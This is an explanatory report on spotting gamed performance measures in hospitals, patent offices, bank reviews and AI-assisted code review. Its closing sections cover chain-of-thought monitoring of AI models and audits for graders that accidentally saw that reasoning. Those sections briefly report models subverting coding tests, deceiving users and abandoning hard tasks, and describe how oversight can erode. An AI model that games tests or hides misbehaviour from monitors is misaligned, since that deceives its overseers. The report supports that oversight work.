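Suppose the bank's average review drops from 20 minutes to 12 in the year it starts to reward closed files. New software that fetches the payslips could explain the drop. But if the reviewer has to make a call to the employer that takes at least three minutes, a one-minute review can't have included the call. The average can hide such reviews, because 30 reviews of one minute and 70 of almost 17 minutes also average 12. The investigator should therefore look at the individual times.

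Identical comments are easy to test. If a reviewer has written "income matches payslip" on 400 files, an auditor can open 40 of them and look for the payslip. The repeated phrase is harmless if the payslip is always there and the figures match. If four of the files have no payslip, the reviewer can't have made the comparison in those four.

A reviewer can work out how much difference missing records could make. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients but records how long only 950 of them stayed, and 912 of those left within the time limit. It reports 96%. If all 50 missing patients were late, the true figure is 91.2%, so a hospital with a 95% target may have met it only because of the gaps. Large gaps are common in hospital data. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019), a study of English emergency departments, had to exclude 14.5% of visits because some details were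 missing.

### Estimating a pile-up at a threshold

In the early 2000s the English National Health Service (NHS) gave star ratings to its trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals and ambulances. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results. One target required ambulances to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies (Category A calls) within eight minutes.

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, compare two patterns in the recorded response times. In one, the number of calls falls gradually as the times get longer. In the other, there is a spike at eight minutes. These invented figures for 1,000 calls show how to measure such a spike:

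| Response time | Calls expected from a smooth trend | Calls recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7 minutes | 90 | 90 |
| 7 to 8 minutes | 80 | 130 |
| 8 to 9 minutes | 70 | 20 |
| 9 to 10 minutes | 60 | 60 |

There are 50 more calls than expected just before the limit and 50 fewer just after it. If the trust reports reaching 760 calls in time, or 76%, removing the excess lowers the figure to 71%, which misses the target.

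A change confined to the minutes on either side of the limit looks more like editing than faster driving, because crews who hurried would probably have shortened their ten-minute journeys too. To find out which it was, the investigator could check the times against the vehicles' satellite trackers. A health regulator, the Commission for Health Improvement, found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times to less than eight minutes.

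A quick formula comes from New Zealand, which in 2009 told hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, sorted the stays of admitted patients at four hospitals into 15-minute intervals and calculated

height of spike = a − (b + c) / 2

where a is the percentage of patients in the last interval before the limit, and b and c are the percentages in the intervals on either side. If a is 9, b is 4 and c is 2, the spike is 6 percentage points high. In 2009 only one of the hospitals had a spike, and it was small. By 2012 three had spikes of around 4 points and the fourth had one of more than 8.

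The formula can overstate how many patients moved. Each patient who shifts from the interval after the limit to the one before it adds 1 to a and subtracts 1 from c, which raises the spike by 1.5.

Gruber and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the whole pattern without the target. They used 24.7 million visits to English emergency departments between 2011 and 2013, when hospitals had to deal with 95% of patients within four hours. Their method has four steps:

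1. Count the patients who left in each 10-minute interval.
2. Set aside the stretch where the target might have changed waiting times, from 180 minutes to some later point.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the remaining intervals and continue it across the gap.
4. Move the end of the gap until the excess before four hours equals the shortfall after it, because the target should move patients without creating new ones.

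The gap ended at 400 minutes. Gruber and colleagues compared the curve with the recorded times and estimated that the target shortened waits by 21 minutes for patients within that stretch, and by 59 minutes for those whose waits fell from over four hours to under four.

The estimate assumes that the target did not affect patients who left within three hours. If doctors had kept those patients waiting so that others would not breach the target, the estimate would be too high. The results changed little when the gap started anywhere from 160 to 200 minutes, which is somewhat reassuring.

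### Whether the patients really left

A spike in emergency department times is harder to interpret than one in ambulance times, because doctors can see which patients are close to the limit and deal with them first. The spike doesn't show whether those patients left earlier or somebody changed the record.

One test uses the last digit of each recorded time. If staff record times accurately, about a tenth should end in each digit from 0 to 9, whereas people who make up a time tend to favour certain digits. Gruber and colleagues concluded from this test that less than 1% of records were likely to be wrong. Tenbensel and colleagues looked only at stays recorded as 360 to 369 minutes, and at one hospital the share of these recorded as exactly 360 reached 24%.

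That 24% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a genuine rush to meet the deadline would also leave more patients at 360 minutes than at 365, and people often round times to the nearest hour. The investigator could check for rounding by looking for the same excess at 300 and 420 minutes, where there is no target.

The digit test also misses some false records. If a nurse takes a patient off the screen after three hours and 52 minutes, but the patient leaves half an hour later, the last digit of the recorded time looks ordinary. Staff at all four New Zealand hospitals described this practice, which they called clock-stopping. The English figure of less than 1% is therefore better read as a minimum.

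Still, editing can't easily explain the whole English spike. In 2011/12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, although missing it could bring fines. If editing had been easy and routine, these hospitals would presumably have edited a few more records. The share of patients admitted to a ward also jumped just before four hours, which suggests doctors were making different decisions. Staff could have caused that jump by editing mainly the times of patients waiting for a bed, but Gruber and colleagues found no sign of such selection when they predicted admissions from patients' age, sex, past illness and arrival by ambulance.

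Deaths are a useful comparison because when a patient dies doesn't depend on a target. CHKS (2016), a healthcare data company, counted more than 300 emergency department deaths in the 239th minute and fewer than 25 in the 241st. Staff must have influenced many of those times through when they declared a death or closed the record.

Patient surveys provide a measure that doesn't depend on hospital staff to record it. According to Bevan and Hood, hospitals reported that 96% of patients spent less than four hours in emergency departments in 2004/05, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. Patients may misremember, or count their time from a different moment. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so patients were noticing some improvement.

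### What the targets achieved

In the official figures, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people were coming. England's targets for planned treatment allow a better comparison, because the rest of the United Kingdom had no star ratings. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had waited more than a year for a planned admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Nicholas Timmins, whom the LSE quotes, had "no doubt" that the targets worked and wrote that waits fell "sharply and steadily".

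There is also evidence that the four-hour target saved lives. Gruber and colleagues estimated that deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the patients it affected, and the version they published in 2023 reports the same figure. They attribute the fall to shorter waits, because the illnesses with the largest cuts in waiting also had the largest falls in deaths but no greater likelihood of extra admissions.

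The target distorted decisions. Admissions among affected patients rose by 4.6 percentage points, but the researchers detected no increase in procedures or days in hospital. Many of the extra patients were apparently admitted only to meet the deadline, so an admission became a less reliable sign that a patient needed a ward. The estimates don't capture the full effect of the policy, since they describe what would happen if the deadline were removed but hospitals kept the staff and computer systems they had acquired because of it.

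A spike is therefore poor evidence of harm on its own. It also isn't inevitable. Straight Statistics' *Whiling away the hours in A&E* describes some English departments that dealt with most patients quickly in 2007–08 and had no last-minute surge. The balance between real improvement and gaming can also change over time. Tenbensel and colleagues found that in New Zealand the real improvements came in the first 18 months and gaming intensified afterwards. An investigator should examine each year separately, because an average over the whole period would combine the early gains with the later gaming.

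### Work that leaves the measured category

In the most serious case in Bevan and Hood, an eye clinic at a major hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. Follow-up appointments are a check because they let the doctor see whether a patient's sight is getting worse. Incident reports showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. The case left no spike, and waiting times for new patients could not have revealed it, but a count of all appointments would have.

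Hospitals also changed when the clock started or stopped. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Another target required patients to reach a bed within 12 hours, and some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. The share of emergency calls that ambulance trusts classed as life-threatening (Category A) ranged from less than 10% to more than 50%. Vague definitions could explain part of that range. To check, an investigator could give several trusts the same 100 call transcripts and compare how they classify them.

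Adding easy cases can raise a result, just as removing hard ones can. At one New Zealand hospital in 2012, 24% of emergency patients had a recorded stay of less than 15 minutes. Many of them went straight to a short-stay unit after a family doctor referred them. That may have been good care, but the emergency department didn't treat them. A department that sees 1,000 patients, 94% of whom leave in time, misses a 95% target. If it also counts 316 people who pass straight through, 24% of the new total, its result rises to 95.4%.

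### League tables and control charts

England resumed ranking its NHS trusts in 2025, now every quarter. The ranking for each type of trust uses an average of many scores (British Orthopaedic Association, 2025), and better performers are to have more autonomy. The average can't show results clustered at a threshold or patients who have left the category, so an investigator still needs the individual records. The Nuffield Trust's *New league tables of limited use to patients* (2025) warned that trusts might focus on whatever raises their rank soonest.

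The Health Foundation's *Snakes and ladders* (2026) finds key flaws in the design of the tables. According to a summary by the TRFT Library and Knowledge Service (2026), it highlights five problems in the latest results for acute hospital trusts and calls for a simpler and more consistent method. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) judges that NHS performance has stabilised, but that the government's competing demands make it unlikely to achieve any of its goals.

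A trust can also move up or down by chance. NHS Providers, which represents the trusts, objected that the tables judge improvement only from one year to the next, and welcomed a commitment to introduce statistical process control. Its basic tool is the control chart, which plots a figure over time between two limits. For a share p measured on n cases, the usual limits are

p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

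Chance rarely takes a figure outside the chart's limits. A related chart uses similar limits to compare many organisations at once. *Do expanded seven-day NHS services improve clinical outcomes?* applied such limits to the share of patients who stayed beyond four hours. One trust, in Hull, crossed the upper limit when its share rose from 5.1% to 16.5% in a year. Another trust was above the limit after a large merger, but the study could not establish why. Crossing a limit is a reason to investigate, but it does not identify the cause.

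Control charts can be very slow to show a decline when findings are rare. Suppose the bank's reviewers handle 200 files a month and find a fault in 5% of them, or about ten. The control limits would then be one finding and 19. If the rate halved to 2.5%, only a month with no findings would fall below the lower limit, which would happen about once in 13 years. With batches of 1,000 files, each batch would have about a four in five chance of showing the fall, but would take five months to fill.

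### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum is faster because it carries the evidence forward from one case to the next. To detect a fall from 5% to 2.5%, the bank starts at zero and updates the sum after every file:

- a file without a finding adds 0.026
- a file with a finding subtracts 0.693
- if the result is below zero, the bank resets it to zero
- if the sum reaches 4, the bank investigates

The first two numbers compare how likely each result is at the lower rate and at the higher one. A file without a finding has a 97.5% chance at the lower rate and a 95% chance at the higher one, so its number is the natural logarithm of 0.975/0.95, which is 0.026. For a file with a finding, the number is the natural logarithm of 0.025/0.05, which is −0.693. The reset stops a long run of findings from lowering the total so far that it would hide a later decline.

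At the old rate, about one file in 20 has a finding. Each finding cancels the effect of about 27 files without one, so the sum keeps falling back towards zero. At the new rate, about one file in 40 has a finding. The 39 files without one add 1.01 and the finding subtracts 0.69, so the sum grows by about 0.32 every 40 files, or 0.008 per file. At that pace it would take roughly 500 files to reach 4, but the reset brings the average closer to 400, which is about two months' work.

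The bank can also expect a false alarm about once every 6,000 files, or every two and a half years. With a lower alarm level, it would detect a real fall sooner but have more false alarms. The calculation assumes that the mix of files stays the same, so the bank should set a new baseline if it starts lending to a different kind of customer.

As with the food inspector's count, a fall in the rate may only mean that there are fewer faults to find, so after an alarm the bank has to seed faults or re-inspect files that passed. Suppose 6.25% of files used to contain a fault and reviewers caught 80% of them, which gives the original rate of 5%. If the rate has halved because reviewers now catch only 40%, a thorough re-inspection of 200 passed files should find about eight missed faults, compared with about one if the rate has halved because half as many files are faulty.

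## Showing that the target is the cause: reviewers judged on throughput

Suppose the re-inspection finds that the bank's reviewers now catch 40% of faults, down from 80%. The bank introduced its target for closed files that year, but it may also have lost its best reviewers, faced more skilful forgers or received more applications.

### Ruling out other causes

Staff changes are the easiest explanation to rule out. If five experienced reviewers each catch 90% of faults and five new ones each catch 60%, the team's average is 75%. If beginners replace three of the experienced reviewers, the average drops to 66%, although nobody has become less careful. The investigator can separate this effect from the target's by comparing each reviewer's catch rate before and after the target was introduced.

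Following the same people doesn't deal with changes that affect everyone, such as better forgeries. For that she needs a group without the target. Suppose the bank introduces it in the north and not in the south:

| Branch | Catch rate before | Catch rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (target) | 80% | 62% | −18 points |
| South (no target) | 78% | 72% | −6 points |

The north would probably have lost about 6 points anyway, so the estimated effect of the target is 12 points. Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that the two branches' catch rates would have changed by the same amount without the target, which she can partly check by comparing their trends before the target came in. It also needs a lot of data, because the estimate combines the errors in four catch rates. With 100 seeded faults per rate, the 12-point estimate has a margin of error of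 17 points. She would need about 400 per rate to reduce that to 9 points.

If the target caused the damage, a tougher target should cause more. The bank could compare branches with targets of 15, 25 and 35 files a day. Managers may have set the toughest targets in branches that were already struggling, so the bank should compare how much each branch's catch rate changed rather than its current level.

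She can also remove the target in some branches. If the catch rate recovers there but not in the branches that keep the target, that is strong evidence that the target caused the drop, especially if the bank chose the branches at random. If the catch rate doesn't recover, the target may still be the cause, because habits can outlast an incentive, as they did in the surrogation experiments.

Controlling for workload requires more care. If a housing boom brought in more applications, the extra work is a rival explanation. But if each reviewer closes more files because of the target, the extra work is how the target weakens review. An analyst who holds reading time per file constant would then wrongly conclude that the target was harmless.

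### Patent examiners with less and less time

Some of the best evidence from a real review process comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. A patent examiner searches earlier patents and publications (prior art) and decides whether an invention is new and not obvious. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't give a reason to refuse must grant the patent. The Office allots hours to each application based on the technology and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion cuts the allotment by 10% to 15%. The examiner then has to finish more applications in the same time, so a promotion works like a higher throughput target.

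Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to study 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and settled by July 2012. About 9,000 examiners had handled them. Frakes and Wasserman published the journal version in 2017. Their basic model is

chance of a grant = examiner's own baseline + effect of the year + effect of the grade

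The baseline lets the model compare each examiner with herself at other grades, so the result doesn't depend on whether lenient examiners win more promotions. The year effect accounts for changes across the whole Office, such as a new policy. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within small groups of examiners in the same field, so examiners at different grades should receive similar cases.

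The table shows the hours allotted for an application in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the change in grant rates across all fields.

| Pay grade | Hours per application | Change in grant rate since GS-7 | Same, allowing for years of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +2.8 points | +1.2 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +6.4 | +1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | +10.2 | +3.2 |
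| GS-13 | 27.5 | +13.5 | +5.0 |
| GS-13, with power to sign some decisions | 25.3 | +16.1 | +7.7 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +19.0 | +10.8 |

Grant rates rise at every step as the hours fall, which is a dose-response pattern. Years of service can't explain this pattern, because grant rates jump at promotion and eventually drift down again while an examiner stays in the same grade. By the ninth year at GS-14, an examiner's grant rate is about 7 percentage points lower than in the first. Examiners may be learning how to build a case for refusal, then losing the time they need to do it at the next promotion.

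They also searched less. A patent lists the prior art that the applicant and the examiner each found. The examiner's share averaged 55%, and it fell by 4 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14. The share of refusal grounds based on obviousness also fell, by 4.4 percentage points. Obviousness is especially slow to argue because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents and show that a skilled person would have combined them.

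Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as much time as a GS-7 examiner, the Office would issue about 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year.

### What else changes with a promotion

Promoted examiners may have less supervision as well as less time. Formal supervision falls only at the last two steps in the table, when examiners gain the power to sign decisions, and grant rates were already rising before then. Supervisors could still relax informally at every step, but an examiner who was slacking would have little reason to cut back most on obviousness refusals, and refusals because an invention is useless or of a kind the law doesn't cover did not fall at all. To produce the pattern within grades, supervisors would also have to relax at each promotion and then gradually tighten up again.

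Senior examiners might receive better applications. Frakes and Wasserman tested this by comparing the share of applicants that were large organisations, which an examiner can't influence, across grades. The share barely changed from GS-11 upwards, but it rose by almost 4 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-11, so the results for the lowest grades are less reliable.

Showing that the extra patents were bad is harder, because junior examiners might refuse too many applications, and a higher grant rate would then be an improvement. Frakes and Wasserman looked at whether owners later paid to renew their patents. After four years, the renewal rate was 22 percentage points lower for patents issued by GS-14 examiners than for those issued by GS-7 examiners, and after eight years it was 42 points lower.

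Those falls look too large for the extra patents to explain. The overall grant rate was 68% and would have been about 14 points lower with GS-7 hours for everyone. This implies a grant rate of roughly 54% at GS-7 and 73% at GS-14, so about a quarter of the patents issued at GS-14 are extra ones. Even if no owner had renewed any of them, they could have lowered the average by only about 26 points. Something else must have contributed to the eight-year fall, and it may have affected the four-year figure too. Later patents cited those from GS-14 about as often as those from GS-7. The first study is therefore much stronger evidence that less time leads to more grants than of how poor the extra patents were.

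### A better test with drug patents

Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, found a better measure of quality. Most companies that patent a drug in the United States also apply to the European Patent Office, which has similar standards and spends more on each examination. If the European office refuses to patent the same invention, the American patent is more likely to be invalid. American examiners have no reason to pursue this measure, so it serves as a check, much as NAEP did for school tests.

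The study covers patents on drugs approved for sale in the United States. Some protect a drug's active ingredient, and others protect secondary features, such as a slow-release capsule. Examiners can search for a chemical structure quickly, so having less time should harm their review of active-ingredient patents less. Those patents therefore serve as the comparison group.

Frakes and Wasserman compared patents issued in the year before each promotion with those issued in the year after. For secondary patents, the share that the European office also allowed fell by 9.7 percentage points after a promotion. For active-ingredient patents it fell by 2.3 points, which could be chance. Because they knew the exact day of each promotion, they could follow the share quarter by quarter, and they found that it was roughly flat beforehand and dropped at the promotion.

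By the end of the following year, the rate had risen back to about where it started. If each drop had lasted, three promotions would have lowered the rate by about 29 points, but examiners at GS-14 were only about 10 points below those at GS-11. Examiners may adapt to the shorter allotment. They may also make a special effort before a promotion and relax afterwards, which would produce a similar dip. Frakes and Wasserman found little sign that examiners who issued sounder patents were promoted faster, so a special effort would have brought little reward.

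In February 2010 the Office gave every examiner two more hours per application, whatever their grade. The quality of secondary patents then rose on the European measure, with no sign of an earlier upward trend. The quality of active-ingredient patents didn't change. Examiners didn't need a promotion to get the extra hours, so relaxing after a promotion can't explain the rise.

These results strongly suggest that the time limits weakened the check. Whether more time would be worth its cost is a separate question. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that spending 50% more time on one year's secondary applications would save more in litigation than it would cost the Office, and would bring forward cheaper generic versions of drugs by a combined 16.9 years. But companies might develop fewer new drugs if they expected shorter monopolies.

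### An order to double output

Software teams now face a similar problem, because AI tools let developers write code faster than their colleagues can read it. A developer submits each change as a pull request, which a colleague can comment on, approve or reject before it is merged into the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

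The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 before the order. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. Review changed in several ways:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
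| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the order, there were about 310 at the end. The number with written human comments rose from 39 to about 65, while the number without them rose from 61 to about 245. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers seem to have given as much close attention as before, but it covered a much smaller share of the code.

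He et al. used difference in differences to find out what had raised output. They compared the change in each developer's output after first using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as use accumulated. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. This dose-response pattern is weaker evidence than the one for patent examiners, because productive developers may use AI more.

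The study's design does not show that the order weakened review. The order applied to everyone on the same day, so there was no unexposed group for comparison, and automated review spread across the company at about the same time. After accounting for each developer's adoption of AI, output rose by only about 10% around the date of the order. The extra code clearly strained the reviewers, but some of it would probably have arrived without a target.

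### Whether reverts can reveal weaker review

When a merged change causes trouble, developers can undo it with another pull request, called a revert. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, though we might expect them to rise if weaker review let more faults through.

This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reverts are a poor substitute for a catch rate, because a fault is reverted only if somebody notices it. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious fault. If reviewers catch half, 20 get through, and if developers later notice and undo a quarter of those, there are five reverts. If the catch rate falls to 25%, 30 faults get through. Developers who read less of the code may also notice fewer of its faults. If they notice and undo only a sixth, there are still five reverts, although 50% more faults got through review.

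Developers can also repair a fault without undoing the change. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. In the days after their AI-written changes were merged, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

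The automated reviewers may also have caught as many faults as people used to, or more. To find out, the company could seed the same faults into pull requests that people review and into those that only software reviews, and compare how many are caught.

### Approval and scrutiny over time

Reviewers may grow less careful even without a target, because they have seen many similar cases. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents in public software projects during the first seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Written comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

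General leniency doesn't seem to explain this. In the same projects, the approval rate for AI-written code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while the rate for human-written code fell from 37.8% to 29.1% by June. AI-written changes were not getting smaller either.

Yu and colleagues think habituation fits best, but they didn't measure the code's quality, and the agents received updates during those months. They argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust better code would have kept commenting as much as before. That argument is weak, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on even if the reviewer reads every line. The median response time also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes the time a pull request spent waiting.

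Other studies have mixed results. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged AI-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which many AI-written pull requests received no review, and another in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. At the company that doubled its output, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others of the same size.

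These findings conflict less than they seem to. More pull requests can receive a human review while each review becomes more superficial. The studies also cover different periods, with Yu and colleagues' data ending around the time unreviewed work begins to fall. They may also differ in whom they count as a reviewer. For 40.1% of AI-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who set the agent to work. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

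None of these studies measured how many faults reviewers caught, but they give an investigator a reason to insist on a comparison group of reviewers who weren't given the new target. If repetition alone makes people less careful, a before-and-after comparison will overstate the target's effect, because some of the decline would have happened anyway.

### The approval feedback loop

A careless approval can let a fault through, and it can also weaken later oversight if developers use it to train the AI system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a feedback loop that could arise without anyone intending it. A person who supervises an AI agent gets tired and starts to approve its plans quickly, perhaps because the explanations read well. The developer treats those approvals as signs of success, so training favours whatever wins quick approval,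 such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. These are easier to skim, so the supervisor's judgement gets worse, and so does the next round of training data.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and researchers have measured only parts of it.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People approve AI work with less scrutiny over time | Yu and colleagues found more approvals and fewer comments, but better code could explain both |
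| Developers train models on users' approval | OpenAI did this with ratings from ChatGPT users in the GPT-4o update |
| Training on approval makes errors harder to spot | Wen and colleagues measured this in small models |
| Careless approvals make the next model worse than careful ones would | Nobody has measured it |
| The new outputs make people more careless still, and the cycle repeats | Nobody has measured it |

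Even if every step in the loop is real, the decline may level off. Suppose fatigue lowers a supervisor's catch rate by 10 points, and training on the resulting approvals lowers it by another 5. If each further round does half as much damage as the one before, the total loss approaches 20 points. The decline would continue unchecked only if each round did at least as much damage as the last.

An experiment could test the unproven link between careless approval and worse models. Researchers could train one copy of a model on approvals from rushed reviewers and another on approvals from unhurried ones, then ask a new group to find the errors in each copy's work. If the group missed more errors in the work of the copy trained on rushed approvals, careless approval would be the likely cause.

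### Less reading and more cancers found

Less human review doesn't always weaken a check. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, reading work was 44.2% lower with AI support, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. False alarms did not rise significantly. Because the women were assigned at random, differences between them are unlikely to explain these results.

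The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts the share read by one radiologist at about 90%. At that rate, 100 mammograms need 110 readings instead of 200, with 90 read once and the riskiest ten read twice. This 45% cut almost exactly matches the saving the trial reported, so the saving came from dropping second readings, not from reading faster.

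Finding more cancers at screening could partly mean finding harmless ones, so the researchers also looked at what screening had missed. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. These were 12% less common with AI support, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. That difference could be chance, but sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose by a statistically significant 6.7 percentage points.

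In the Swedish programme, a radiologist still read every mammogram, whereas 32% of the software company's pull requests received no human review. The screening software assigned the second reader to the cases where cancer was most likely, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that it also gave the radiologists decision support. The researchers judged the new system by the cancers it found and missed, while the company's target counted only merged pull requests.

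The trial tested these features together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show what would happen if a hospital adopted the software and then told its radiologists to read more mammograms an hour. A hospital that did both would have to count its interval cancers again.

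## When AI training touches the reasoning that monitors read

AI developers also monitor models' reasoning, a check that works best when nobody is trying to improve its results. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, often a second AI model, reads that text for signs that the first model is about to misbehave. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one AI agent to review both the actions and the reasoning of another.

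OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that monitoring models' chains of thought had exposed them subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called such monitoring a promising but fragile opportunity. Like every other way of overseeing AI, it misses some misbehaviour. They asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, meaning how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing.

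A developer could penalise a model whenever its reasoning looks bad. Most try not to, because training on the reasoning can make it less informative while much of the misbehaviour continues. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, amended its report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still refrained from training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). Like the NAEP scores in Kentucky and Texas, which no teacher was paid to raise, the reasoning is useful largely because it is not a direct target.

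### The incidents disclosed in 2026

In reinforcement learning, a grader (a program or another AI model) gives each attempt at a task a reward. If the grader's input includes the model's chain of thought, the reward can depend on how the reasoning reads, and training may then change the reasoning as well as the work.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) disclosed that a technical error had caused this in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. The affected episodes were concentrated late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

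Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed a separate and much larger error. In about 8% of the episodes used to train Claude Mythos Preview, the reward code had access to the chain of thought. The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the February disclosure had covered only the smaller error in Opus 4.6's training.

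OpenAI made a similar mistake. It built a system to detect this kind of exposure, ran it on past training runs, and found that some graders had received the chains of thought of recent models. OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Redwood's published assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

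Before that disclosure, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping the chain of thought out of training. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a training process has this fault.

Redwood speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for making sure that every task kept the reasoning from the grader. If so, this check resembled the unused reports on operating limits at Texas City, which also had no owner. Redwood estimates that a few hours of work would have revealed the error in the earlier models, and a couple of weeks would have produced a fairly reliable way to catch such errors before training.

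### Inspecting what the grader received

The simplest test is to open a random sample of the exact inputs to the grader and look for reasoning text. Redwood suggests 100 inputs. The formula for random audits gives the chance that the sample includes at least one exposed chain of thought:

| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 inputs include one | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
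| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

An inspection of 100 inputs would almost certainly have caught the larger error at Anthropic and almost certainly have missed the smaller one.

These errors tend to cluster, so auditors can find a rare one without reading 30,000 inputs. A fault in the code for one kind of task can affect every episode of that kind. Suppose a task accounts for one episode in 10,000, and its grader always receives the reasoning. A single input from that task would reveal the error, so it's better to check a few inputs from every kind of task than 100 from the whole run. Redwood Research also suggests that some audits should focus on the most influential parts of training, such as the end.

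The inspector has to know that the reasoning should not be there. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4, also had its chains of thought exposed, which Redwood attributes to unclear priorities at Anthropic about whether to avoid exposing them. The first model may be trained with the fault, because there may be no representative sample of episodes to inspect before the first training run. An inspection after Opus 4.6 could still have protected Mythos Preview.

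### Changing the reasoning and scoring again

Finding the reasoning in a grader's input doesn't show that it affected the reward. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, Redwood proposes that the developer test for an effect by changing only the reasoning in a random sample of finished episodes and having the grader score them again.

If ordinary deterministic code calculates the reward, any change in the score after altering only the reasoning proves that the code uses the reasoning. An AI grader may give different scores to the same input, so the developer also has to score some unaltered episodes twice. Suppose 3% of scores change when the input stays the same, and 4% change when the reasoning is altered. By the earlier formula for comparing two rates, the developer needs about 5,300 episodes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If only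 3.1% of scores change when the reasoning is altered, the developer needs about 460,000 in each group.

The choice of alteration also matters. A grader might ignore most reasoning but give a lower score for any admission of cheating. Swapping one harmless paragraph for another would not reveal this, so the developer should add admissions of cheating to some episodes, much as the bank planted forged payslips.

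This test could settle an argument about the Anthropic error. Two readers debated it in the comments on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, but neither had any scores to compare. One argued that the exposure would have had no effect, because the reward for tasks such as computer use depends on whether the model completed the task. The other replied that a grader could easily penalise a stated intention to cheat, even if it was only meant to judge completion. Anthropic's account gives the second reader some support. In some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which judge the quality of a response, so it had more opportunity to affect the reward than it would under a simple test of the result.

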